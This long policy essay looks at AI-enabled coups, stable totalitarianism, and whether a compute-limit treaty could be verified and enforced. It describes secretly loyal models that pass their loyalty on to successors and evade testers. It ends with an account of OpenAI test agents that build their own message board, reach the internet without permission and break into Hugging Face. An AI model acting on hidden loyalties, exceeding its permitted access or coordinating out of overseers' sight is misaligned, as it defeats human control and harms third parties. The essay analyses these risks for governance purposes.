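Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people, and that a small group, or even one person, could then take over an established democracy. A head of state might do this openly. For example, an army under threat of war might buy robots to replace its infantry, and the president, as commander-in-chief, might insist on being able to command them. If the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling what they should do when the two conflict, some robots may carry out an illegal order. Even a partly automated army could be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the way.

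The loyalty could also be hidden. Today, building a secret loyalty into a leading AI model would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. But a chief executive whose research staff were mostly AIs could order them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model would make its successor loyal too, and so on, until armies and ministries were buying descendants that had passed every security test. Outside testers might have little chance of finding the loyalty if the company's AI was much more capable than theirs.

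A few people could keep the best AI for themselves. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would matter far more if AI research sped up. Executives or officials with sole access could use the AI to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a campaign against their opponents. They could build a secret force even if the state had not automated its army.

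Forethought's researchers combine all of this in a story about Project Prometheus, a US government programme that takes over frontier AI in 2030. Its director replaces the human researchers with AIs that answer only to him and has them build hidden loyalty into every later system. When he disagrees with the president about a foreign conflict, he surrounds the White House with the army's robots.

Part of this scenario is much closer than when the coup report came out in April 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Each researcher AI replaces is one fewer person who might object to an order or expose it. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft,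 warn that the usual checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. The military part is further off. No country has replaced its infantry with robots, and building millions of them would take factories that other people could see.

Solving alignment would not remove the danger of a coup, since an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would be ideal for staging one. Unsolved alignment would offer little protection, because a plotter might rely on an AI that only seemed loyal and later took power for itself, leaving no human in control.

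A single worldwide project would make most of these problems worse. Nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and if its own AIs did the checking, they might have the same loyalties. Every army and ministry would depend on one supplier for its AI. Forethought's researchers therefore advise against centralising AI unless other risks make it necessary.

### A regime with nothing outside it

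Even the worst regimes of the twentieth century eventually fell or softened. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes this to foreign enemies, resistance at home and the difficulty of finding a successor. Foreign armies ended the rule of Hitler and the Khmer Rouge, and the Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Gorbachev came to power. AI could weaken all three obstacles. A state far ahead in AI could defeat or intimidate its rivals, and surveillance could expose a resistance movement almost as soon as it formed. A dictator could make an AI their successor, with many copies and error-correcting software to keep its goals from changing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model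 and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies.

A world government that went bad would have no foreign enemies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it, since they would have nowhere else to go.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument without relying on AI. In extracts from an essay on stable totalitarianism, published on Econlib (2005), he describes a dilemma for totalitarian states. Such a regime lasts only if its next leaders believe in it as firmly as the last ones did, so it has to protect them from demoralising foreign influences. But if it shuts out the world, it falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals and no foreign influences.

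Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last for a thousand more, at 5%, as he recalled on Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours also quotes his estimates for two cases: 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. The 250-fold difference is not an estimate of what a treaty would do, because the 25% includes worlds in which a totalitarian state conquered all the others. A world that united by agreement might be a good deal safer, although it would still lack outside rivals.

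80,000 Hours puts the chance of permanent rule in roughly the next century at about 0.3%. It multiplies three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates are close, though both are guesses. For someone who is sure that AI will make permanent rule possible and that somebody will try to establish it, the 80,000 Hours estimate rises to 5%.

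Herb Kahler, one of Caplan's readers, replied that a would-be despot in a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as the usual excuse for seizing extraordinary powers. That is a fair point about world governments in general, but an authority over AI would always have an excuse, because it would exist to prevent a danger that could come from any data centre.

Even without a tyrant in charge, a single authority could do lasting harm by making a mistake. In the late 1950s West Germany allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, while an American regulator refused to approve it. A world regulator that made the German decision would have allowed the drug in the United States too. Doctors discovered the harm within a few years and governments withdrew the drug, but mistakes about AI could be harder to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse point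 out that two countries could build AIs to enforce a treaty, which might then persist even if both came to regret it. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AIs drafted and interpreted the laws, people might be unable to understand them or work out which ones to change.

### Strong policing as the price of survival

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the starkest argument for accepting the dangers of a single authority. The hypothesis is that technology will eventually make the destruction of civilisation almost certain unless governments become far better at policing individuals and restraining one another. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes Bostrom's example of a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment,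 there would be about 8,000 such people, and governments would have to stop nearly all of them before they acted.

Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. The world would also need an authority able to overrule any state that refused to monitor its citizens, because a single such state could endanger everyone.

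80,000 Hours thinks people are mistaken when they read Bostrom's argument as a call for a global surveillance state. Bostrom describes what would be necessary if the world were vulnerable, and he leaves open whether strong policing and global governance would be desirable overall. He accepts that if the wrong group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. But he doubts that the world could safely wait until the danger was obvious, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a deadly discovery might give only days of warning. Caplan, by contrast, argues from history that few problems proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and that uniting the world against a threat could be more dangerous than the threat itself.

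How much policing AI would require depends on how hard it is to build a dangerous system. While that takes a huge data centre, an authority can monitor those buildings without monitoring everyone. If better chips and algorithms let anyone do it on a home computer, Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis would apply in full, and only something like the surveillance tags he describes people wearing around their necks might be enough. People who dread a surveillance state therefore have a reason to want a limit on AI development early, while a fairly light one would work. But the limit would also have to slow research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, and policing what scientists may study is itself intrusive.

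The hypothesis does not settle who should hold the power, because a superpower that imposed order on everyone else would prevent the catastrophe as effectively as a treaty among democracies.

### Narrow treaties and powerful companies

The dangers of a world government are a weaker argument against the looser bodies that most AI treaties would set up. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, observes that some scholars envision a formal world state while others want a much looser system. The Cato Institute argues that the world can solve its problems without a world government, which leaves room for treaties.

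The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without acquiring an army or territory. Narrow bodies like this have been more likely to give in to a powerful member than to seize power themselves. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, of mismanagement and pressed the other members to remove him, which they did. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back. A relevant question about an AI authority, then, is what somebody would gain by capturing it.

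| Type of authority | What its captor would gain | Who could still resist |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and publish reports | Secrets about data centres, and the ability to make false accusations | Every government |
| A body that can shut down data centres anywhere | A veto over the world's AI, which it could use to favour its friends | Governments whose armies don't depend on those data centres |
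| A single project that builds the most capable AI | The most capable AI | Perhaps nobody |

A government would need little trust in the inspectors, because it could expel them if it caught them lying. The single project would depend on its leaders and their successors staying honest.

Leaving AI to several companies doesn't spread power very widely either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. Forethought's researchers think a coup is much more likely with one leading project, but they still see a serious risk with several, because an executive or senior official at any of them could exploit their position. Critics of a world authority should therefore compare it with a handful of executives and heads of state, not with a world in which everyone has an equal say. Sienicki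 and Sienicki argue that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, because much depends on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account. Companies still face courts, governments and competitors, while a world authority would be constrained only by the limits its founders gave it and whatever power its members had kept.

### Safeguards and how they have fared

One way to limit an authority is to make its work easy to stop and hard to continue. In the government project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, even a junior technician could briefly halt a training run, but the board could approve the next stage only by a supermajority. The UN Security Council has a cruder version of this, in which any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The veto has often kept the Council from acting when one of those five was the problem.

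OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The staff prevailed because OpenAI could not function without them. If AIs could run a project, a threat by staff to resign would have little effect, and the outcome would depend on whose orders the AIs followed.

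It is important to publish the rules that AIs follow, so that outsiders can see what a model ought to refuse. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's rules for its model Claude. They count a global takeover by a group of people using AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, and explicitly include "Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself" among the people who might attempt one. They also express some optimism about a future in which power is about as balanced as it is today. However, no international authority has relied on published rules yet, and a company can rewrite its own.

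Such rules are also hard to write. Suppose two people each claim to be the lawful president. If the AIs defer to a committee that interprets their rules, the committee could use the AIs to take over. If the AIs decide for themselves, they might act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought's researchers have no full solution and recommend testing the AIs and their rules on a huge number of strange cases beforehand.

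Outside auditors could check whether a model follows its published rules if they could examine its training, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would. Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends and storing it in several places. A changed fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty trained into the model from the start. For that reason, armies should buy AI from several independent developers so that no single developer could subvert all their weapons, but a worldwide monopoly would leave them with only one supplier.

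Auditors also depend on insiders who are willing to talk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees take a disagreement about safety to a three-person panel, ideally drawn from outside their chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this process as a model, but reports that fear of retaliation has often kept people in government agencies from using such channels. Most of these agencies forbid retaliation, but it has occasionally happened. She suggests letting a representative speak for dissenters so that they can stay anonymous.

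An authority could also have an expiry date. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and any member could end it after 1936 with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, so the treaty lapsed just when the world needed it, and a naval arms race followed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 25-year term, but when this ran out in 1995, its members removed the limit and made the treaty permanent. Finke examined both of these and several other treaties on weapons and the environment, and found none that specified what conditions in the world would end the whole treaty.

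The founders of a single authority may make it permanent by accident if their treaty has no terms for ending or leaving it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members of such a treaty generally cannot withdraw unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke recommends that an AI treaty start with a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Companies might use that term to prepare to race as soon as it ended, so the treaty might also have to restrict their preparations.

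### What one would have to believe

Someone who fears both losing control of AI and permanent tyranny can compare them roughly. Let L be the number of percentage points by which an authority would lower the chance of an irreversible loss of control, and T the number by which it would raise the chance of permanent tyranny. If tyranny is w times as bad as losing control, the authority is worth having when

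L > wT

The next table shows the largest T that would be acceptable under various beliefs. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance of losing control without the authority | Share of that risk the authority removes | Largest acceptable T if both are equally bad | Largest acceptable T if tyranny is half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | half | 25 points | 50 points |
| 10% | half | 5 points | 10 points |
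| 10% | a fifth | 2 points | 4 points |
| 2% | half | 1 point | 2 points |

Someone whose views match the first row could accept almost any authority that worked, since even Caplan's 25% estimate of the risk of tyranny in a world with one country would only roughly cancel the benefit. Someone whose views match the last row should refuse any authority that raised that risk by more than one or two percentage points. The value of w depends mostly on how long the tyranny would last. 80,000 Hours thinks a totalitarian regime that never ended could be as bad as extinction or worse, but one overthrown after a century would be far less bad than either.

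T can also be negative, because without any authority the winner of an AI race might end up ruling everyone. A treaty that kept everybody, including its own officials, from building superintelligence would make this less likely, so it could reduce both the risk of tyranny and the risk of losing control. A single project could not do the same, because it would build what a tyrant would want to capture.

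A limit with inspectors is therefore worth the risk even for someone who puts the chance of losing control at a few per cent, as long as the limit works and the inspectors' powers stay narrow. A single project is much harder to justify. Its supporters have to believe that people will probably lose control otherwise, that a monopoly would be considerably more careful than separate companies under common rules, and that the world could still replace the project's leaders after it succeeded.

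The features that make an authority safe also tend to make it weak. Finke recommends a four-month exit clause, which would keep an authority from trapping its members, but a reckless government could use it to leave and start building its own AI system.

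## Whether a worldwide limit could be verified and enforced

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would be harder to leave than the treaty Finke recommends. A departing government would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI chips. This rule would be much safer if it worked, but other countries would have to enforce it on a government that had already decided to leave. The draft sets out its rules article by article, so it is a good test of how far anyone could check and enforce a worldwide limit.

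### What the draft forbids

The draft bans superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test an unfinished model for that ability, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
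|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only approved techniques, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms make models of a given size more capable each year. A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

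The United States and China would form an executive council above this technical body, and each would have a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Finding the chips

Governments can monitor compute because very few companies make the chips that provide it. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory the chips need. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

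Large data centres are also hard to hide. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit, and 100,000 of these chips draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Companies now plan frontier data centres that draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to register every such cluster, with its location and serial numbers where possible, and would update the register every 90 days. They would announce any move two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

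The next table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast clusters of different sizes could reach the limits and how long authorities would take to bring those clusters under monitoring.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
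| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

They think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those under 100 to be quite difficult to find. That may be enough as long as dangerous AI needs many chips. Dozens of models have used more than 10²⁴ operations in training without causing a global catastrophe, so a dangerous one would probably need far more with today's methods. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, would take about four months on 100,000 hidden chips and 32 years on 1,000.

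Chips that have already been sold are a bigger problem than new ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The wide range is a bad sign, because it means nobody outside knew where the chips had gone even though the United States was trying to stop the trade. If the true number is near the top of the range, a government could build the four-month cluster with a tenth of them, though it would still have to power them without anyone noticing.

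Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. In 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, it would have to switch its chips off. Chips that securely report their own use might take two to five years to develop, so at first inspectors would need to be there in person.

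The slow-cable method is probably less reliable now, because a model attempting tasks in reinforcement learning looks a lot like one in ordinary use. The draft also allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Few governments would sign without that concession, but those sites are where a government would most likely cheat.

### Better algorithms

Counting chips works only while the number needed stays large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 14 in six years, which is below the draft's threshold for registration. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by itself saved about two years' worth of computation.

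The draft therefore restricts research as well. States would ban or closely supervise work on better training methods for general AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as drug discovery could continue. Each country would set up an agency to warn researchers, punish those who broke the rules, and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside organisations that formerly built AI.

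Restricting AI research is imaginable because there are few leading researchers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and some of them could become critical if the present leaders stopped. The closest legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about designing nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone thought of it. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case.

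A small group could test a new training method on 16 unregistered chips without satellites detecting it. Whistleblowers would be the best hope of discovering the experiment, and the draft offers them and their families asylum abroad. The draft acknowledges that research by a few people on ordinary hardware is much harder to catch than a large project.

Since they wrote the draft, AI has also begun to do this research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence. This is now the most outdated assumption in the draft, because a year later, Anthropic estimated that AI was doing about a quarter of the company's research and development. Under the draft, anyone could keep running a model that does this research, so inspectors would have to check what it was working on as well as whether someone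 was training a new one. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder and say it would require more invasive measures.

### Models that people already have

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can transfer capability to a smaller model using very little compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its much larger model, R1. One of these small models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, and that version solved 47%.

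A rough calculation shows how easily this could escape the draft's limits. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the total would be

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁵) × 5,000 × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

That is less than a sixth of the amount at which monitoring begins, and sixteen H100s could do it in about a day. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, so it threatens a limit on the frontier less than a new algorithm would, but it is a serious threat to any plan that relies on only a few actors having today's most capable models.

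Developers can also train a model on chips in many places. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents, each with eight H100s. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, enough to require approval under the draft. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so splitting them up would not make such a run legal, but each machine on its own would fall below the registration threshold. But the project never used more than 112 H100s at once. Someone who wanted 100,000 would have to hide thousands of sites instead of one, and pay thousands of people to keep quiet.

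Nobody can recall open-weight models after people have downloaded them, so the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would try to stop people from improving them by capping further training at 10²³ operations. This leaves a gap, because by their own figures sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to register, can perform that many operations in about 73 days. People can also make an old model more capable without any training, by giving it better tools or instructions. The agreement would therefore come too late for any dangerous model whose weights are already public when it starts, and the number of such models grows with each month of delay.

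### Violators and states that refuse to join

A state that refused to join could not buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from any member. Members could also stop it from renting chips in their data centres. Nearly every country depends on imported chips, so these restrictions would be a strong reason to join. Taiwan makes most of these chips, and its disputed status would complicate its membership. But it already accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

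If one member suspected another, the accused would have 36 hours to respond and five days to explain. The council could then order an inspection, and the accused would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions, ranging from computer sabotage to bombing a data centre. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone.

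These powers look much weaker if one of the two leading members cheats. An inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, which at first means the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no country has ever requested one. The veto would also let either country block a finding that its air strike had been unjustified.

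The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own spies and satellites and giving them everything the technical body learns. If China refused an inspection, the United States would know and could prepare, but it could not safely bomb a data centre near Shanghai. The agreement could probably rely on force against a small country. Between the two great powers, it would depend on each believing that superintelligence was as dangerous to itself as to its rival, and on each being able to detect the other's violations early enough to respond.

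Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a deterrent that doesn't need inspectors. Governments and companies would publicly agree, in advance, that anyone who breaks an agreement on AI should lose more than they gain. The superintelligence itself would enforce this. If it shared ordinary human values, it would understand treachery, and it would have learned about the agreement from its training data. It might then punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. If it didn't share those values, building it would have been a disaster for the cheaters anyway.

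This argument would mostly deter people who expect to build an AI with a conscience. A government that cheats is more likely to want one that simply obeys. Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for promises would be untrustworthy even to its makers, but a dictator may think obedience is enough. Cheaters also seldom think of themselves as cheaters. They would say the other side broke the agreement first, and the AI would have to decide who was right. An AI that punishes people for treachery on its own judgement is also close to what many supporters of a limit fear. The declaration would take almost no effort to make, and Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives slightly.

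### When the limit should end

Most people who want a limit expect to lift it someday, and governments will ask how before they sign. Finke compares seven ways to decide when to relax a limit, using four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has fallen, even though companies will try to meet it as cheaply as they can. It is verifiable if everyone can agree that it has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom it leaves each state and how well similar conditions have worked in past treaties.

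| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all members must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
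| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only readiness scores high on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion, but readiness is very hard to define. Suppose the condition were that paid experts must fail to make a model produce dangerous content. In one test Finke describes, experts spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

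An absence of incidents is easier to measure but could mislead. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause a few more. And a decade without incidents under the limit would be little evidence of what would happen without it.

Finke wants a new organisation to settle the question. It would have five years to propose conditions, and if its members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The plan is modest and realistic, but it gives a lot of power to any government that wants to race, because that government could reject every proposal for five years, refuse an extension, and start training as soon as the limit ended.

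The draft agreement has the opposite weakness, because states that fear being trapped might never join. The agreement has no end date, and a state that leaves must first give up its chips and remains a legitimate target for protective actions if it starts building superintelligence. Finke includes an exit clause only so that members can keep ahead of outsiders, and would omit it if no outsider could build frontier AI.

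### What nuclear history and CERN show

The Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear work failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who would give up what first. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed in June 1946 that the United States destroy its bombs only once the controls were working, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and wanted to keep its Security Council veto. Stalin was already building a bomb, which he tested in 1949, and Baruch's terms would have required Soviet scientists to stop while the Americans still had both the weapons and the knowledge.

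An AI agreement would start from a more equal position than Baruch's plan did, because China is only months behind the United States. The draft has both countries stop at the same time and gives each a veto, which avoids the two points on which Baruch and the Soviets disagreed. But the vetoes also make the two most important members the hardest to punish. Baruch's plan might have failed even with a veto, because Stalin wanted a bomb more than he feared one.

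The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has done well at watching what countries declare. It monitors more than 700 sites, with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. No country is known to have built a bomb with material taken from a site while the agency was monitoring it. When South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had secretly built and dismantled six bombs, inspectors confirmed its account.

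The agency's worst failures involved places it didn't know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and found nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work. For AI, this is a reason to search for hidden chips from the start rather than rely on the register.

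In North Korea, inspectors detected the violation but enforcement failed. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that the country had made plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, later expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions didn't stop it. A superintelligence treaty would be useless if inspectors caught a violator and no effective action followed for 14 years.

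The best precedent for two rivals monitoring each other may be the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's sites hundreds of times in the first few years, shared data from missile tests and each got rid of thousands of warheads. This shows that enemies can accept inspections, but they were counting missiles, which, unlike AI, don't become three times more effective every year. The arrangement also didn't last. As Finke recounts, Russia suspended its part in the successor treaty in 2023, and that treaty has now expired.

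CERN is a fair comparison for sharing the cost of a laboratory but a poor one for enforcing a limit. European governments founded it in 1954 to do physics with no military purpose and to publish the results. Nobody could get rich or win a war by cheating, so CERN never needed inspectors. A joint AI laboratory would make something that every member might want to steal or keep for itself. Even CERN, which had worked with Soviet scientists during the Cold War, ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

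### Where governments stand

In September 2026, at a summit that otherwise produced no major breakthroughs, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also planned regular talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks involve no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

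The channel could still be valuable in an emergency. If an escaped AI attacked Chinese banks from American servers, Beijing might mistake it for an act of war, and a quick call could prevent a military response. But shortly before the November talks, neither government had said publicly who would answer the call or what would happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). To make the call, a government would also have to admit that it had lost control of an AI, probably before it knew how bad the situation was.

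President Trump ruled out much more than this on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He said AI had some "bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully, but that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for "super intelligence". He announced no new policy, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which quotes the speech. The American position could change under another president or after a frightening incident. Until it does, no agreement like the draft can start, because the draft requires the United States to help lead it.

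American export controls are a further obstacle. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that, days before the speech, the United States had moved to limit several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The draft would require nearly the reverse, since members could normally sell AI chips to each other as long as inspectors tracked them. Amodei welcomed the incident channel, and his plan to combine such cooperation with export controls may work for sharing test results. But China seems much less likely to open all its data centres to American inspectors while the United States refuses to sell it chips.

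China sounds more willing. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July 2025 his premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, perhaps based in Shanghai. But the proposal emphasised helping poorer countries get AI, and it included no ceiling on capability or right to inspect Chinese laboratories. Xi also urged wider use of AI at the Shenzhen summit. China risks little by praising global rules while the United States is certain to refuse them, so nobody knows what China would accept in a real negotiation.

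The United Nations has so far set up forums to study and discuss AI, but they have no power to limit it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts write a yearly report but don't tell governments what to do. The dialogue has meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. A panel like this could help later if governments needed a source that both Washington and Beijing believed.

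Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the full agreement soon, and they sketch six stages leading to it. The second stage includes a secure line between the governments of the United States and China. Each year, the two would also tell each other in confidence what their most consequential AI systems can do and where their data centres are, and they would give notice before any very large training run. Neither country would have to stop building anything. Each could check the other's declarations against what its own satellites and spies had found, and would learn whether the other told the truth before agreeing to a limit that depended on honest declarations.

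## How close loss of control is, and whether it justifies haste

Governments could start exchanging declarations about AI within a year and still take a decade to agree on a limit. Many people who fear losing control of AI doubt that the world has a decade. Their argument for hurrying runs as follows:

1. AI becomes more capable faster than institutions can respond.
2. Once people lose control of a sufficiently capable AI, they may never regain it.
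3. Rules must therefore be in force before anyone builds such an AI, even if the evidence of danger is incomplete.

The two premises aren't quite enough to establish the conclusion, which also depends on how soon dangerous AI may arrive and how well governments legislate under pressure. If such an AI were fifty years away, even slow institutions would be ready in time. And if rushed rules tended to be bad and hard to undo, waiting might be safer even if the AI were close. Some of the best evidence on these questions comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI lost track of what its own agents were doing.

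### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck asked each other for help on a message board they had made, then searched other companies' computers for answers. In July they broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The source for the 27 June warning is a letter from Representative Casar's office, which criticises OpenAI for letting the tests continue.

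| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices such activity around this time |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, which OpenAI repairs before it resumes testing |
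| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes an announcement |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They also took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal.

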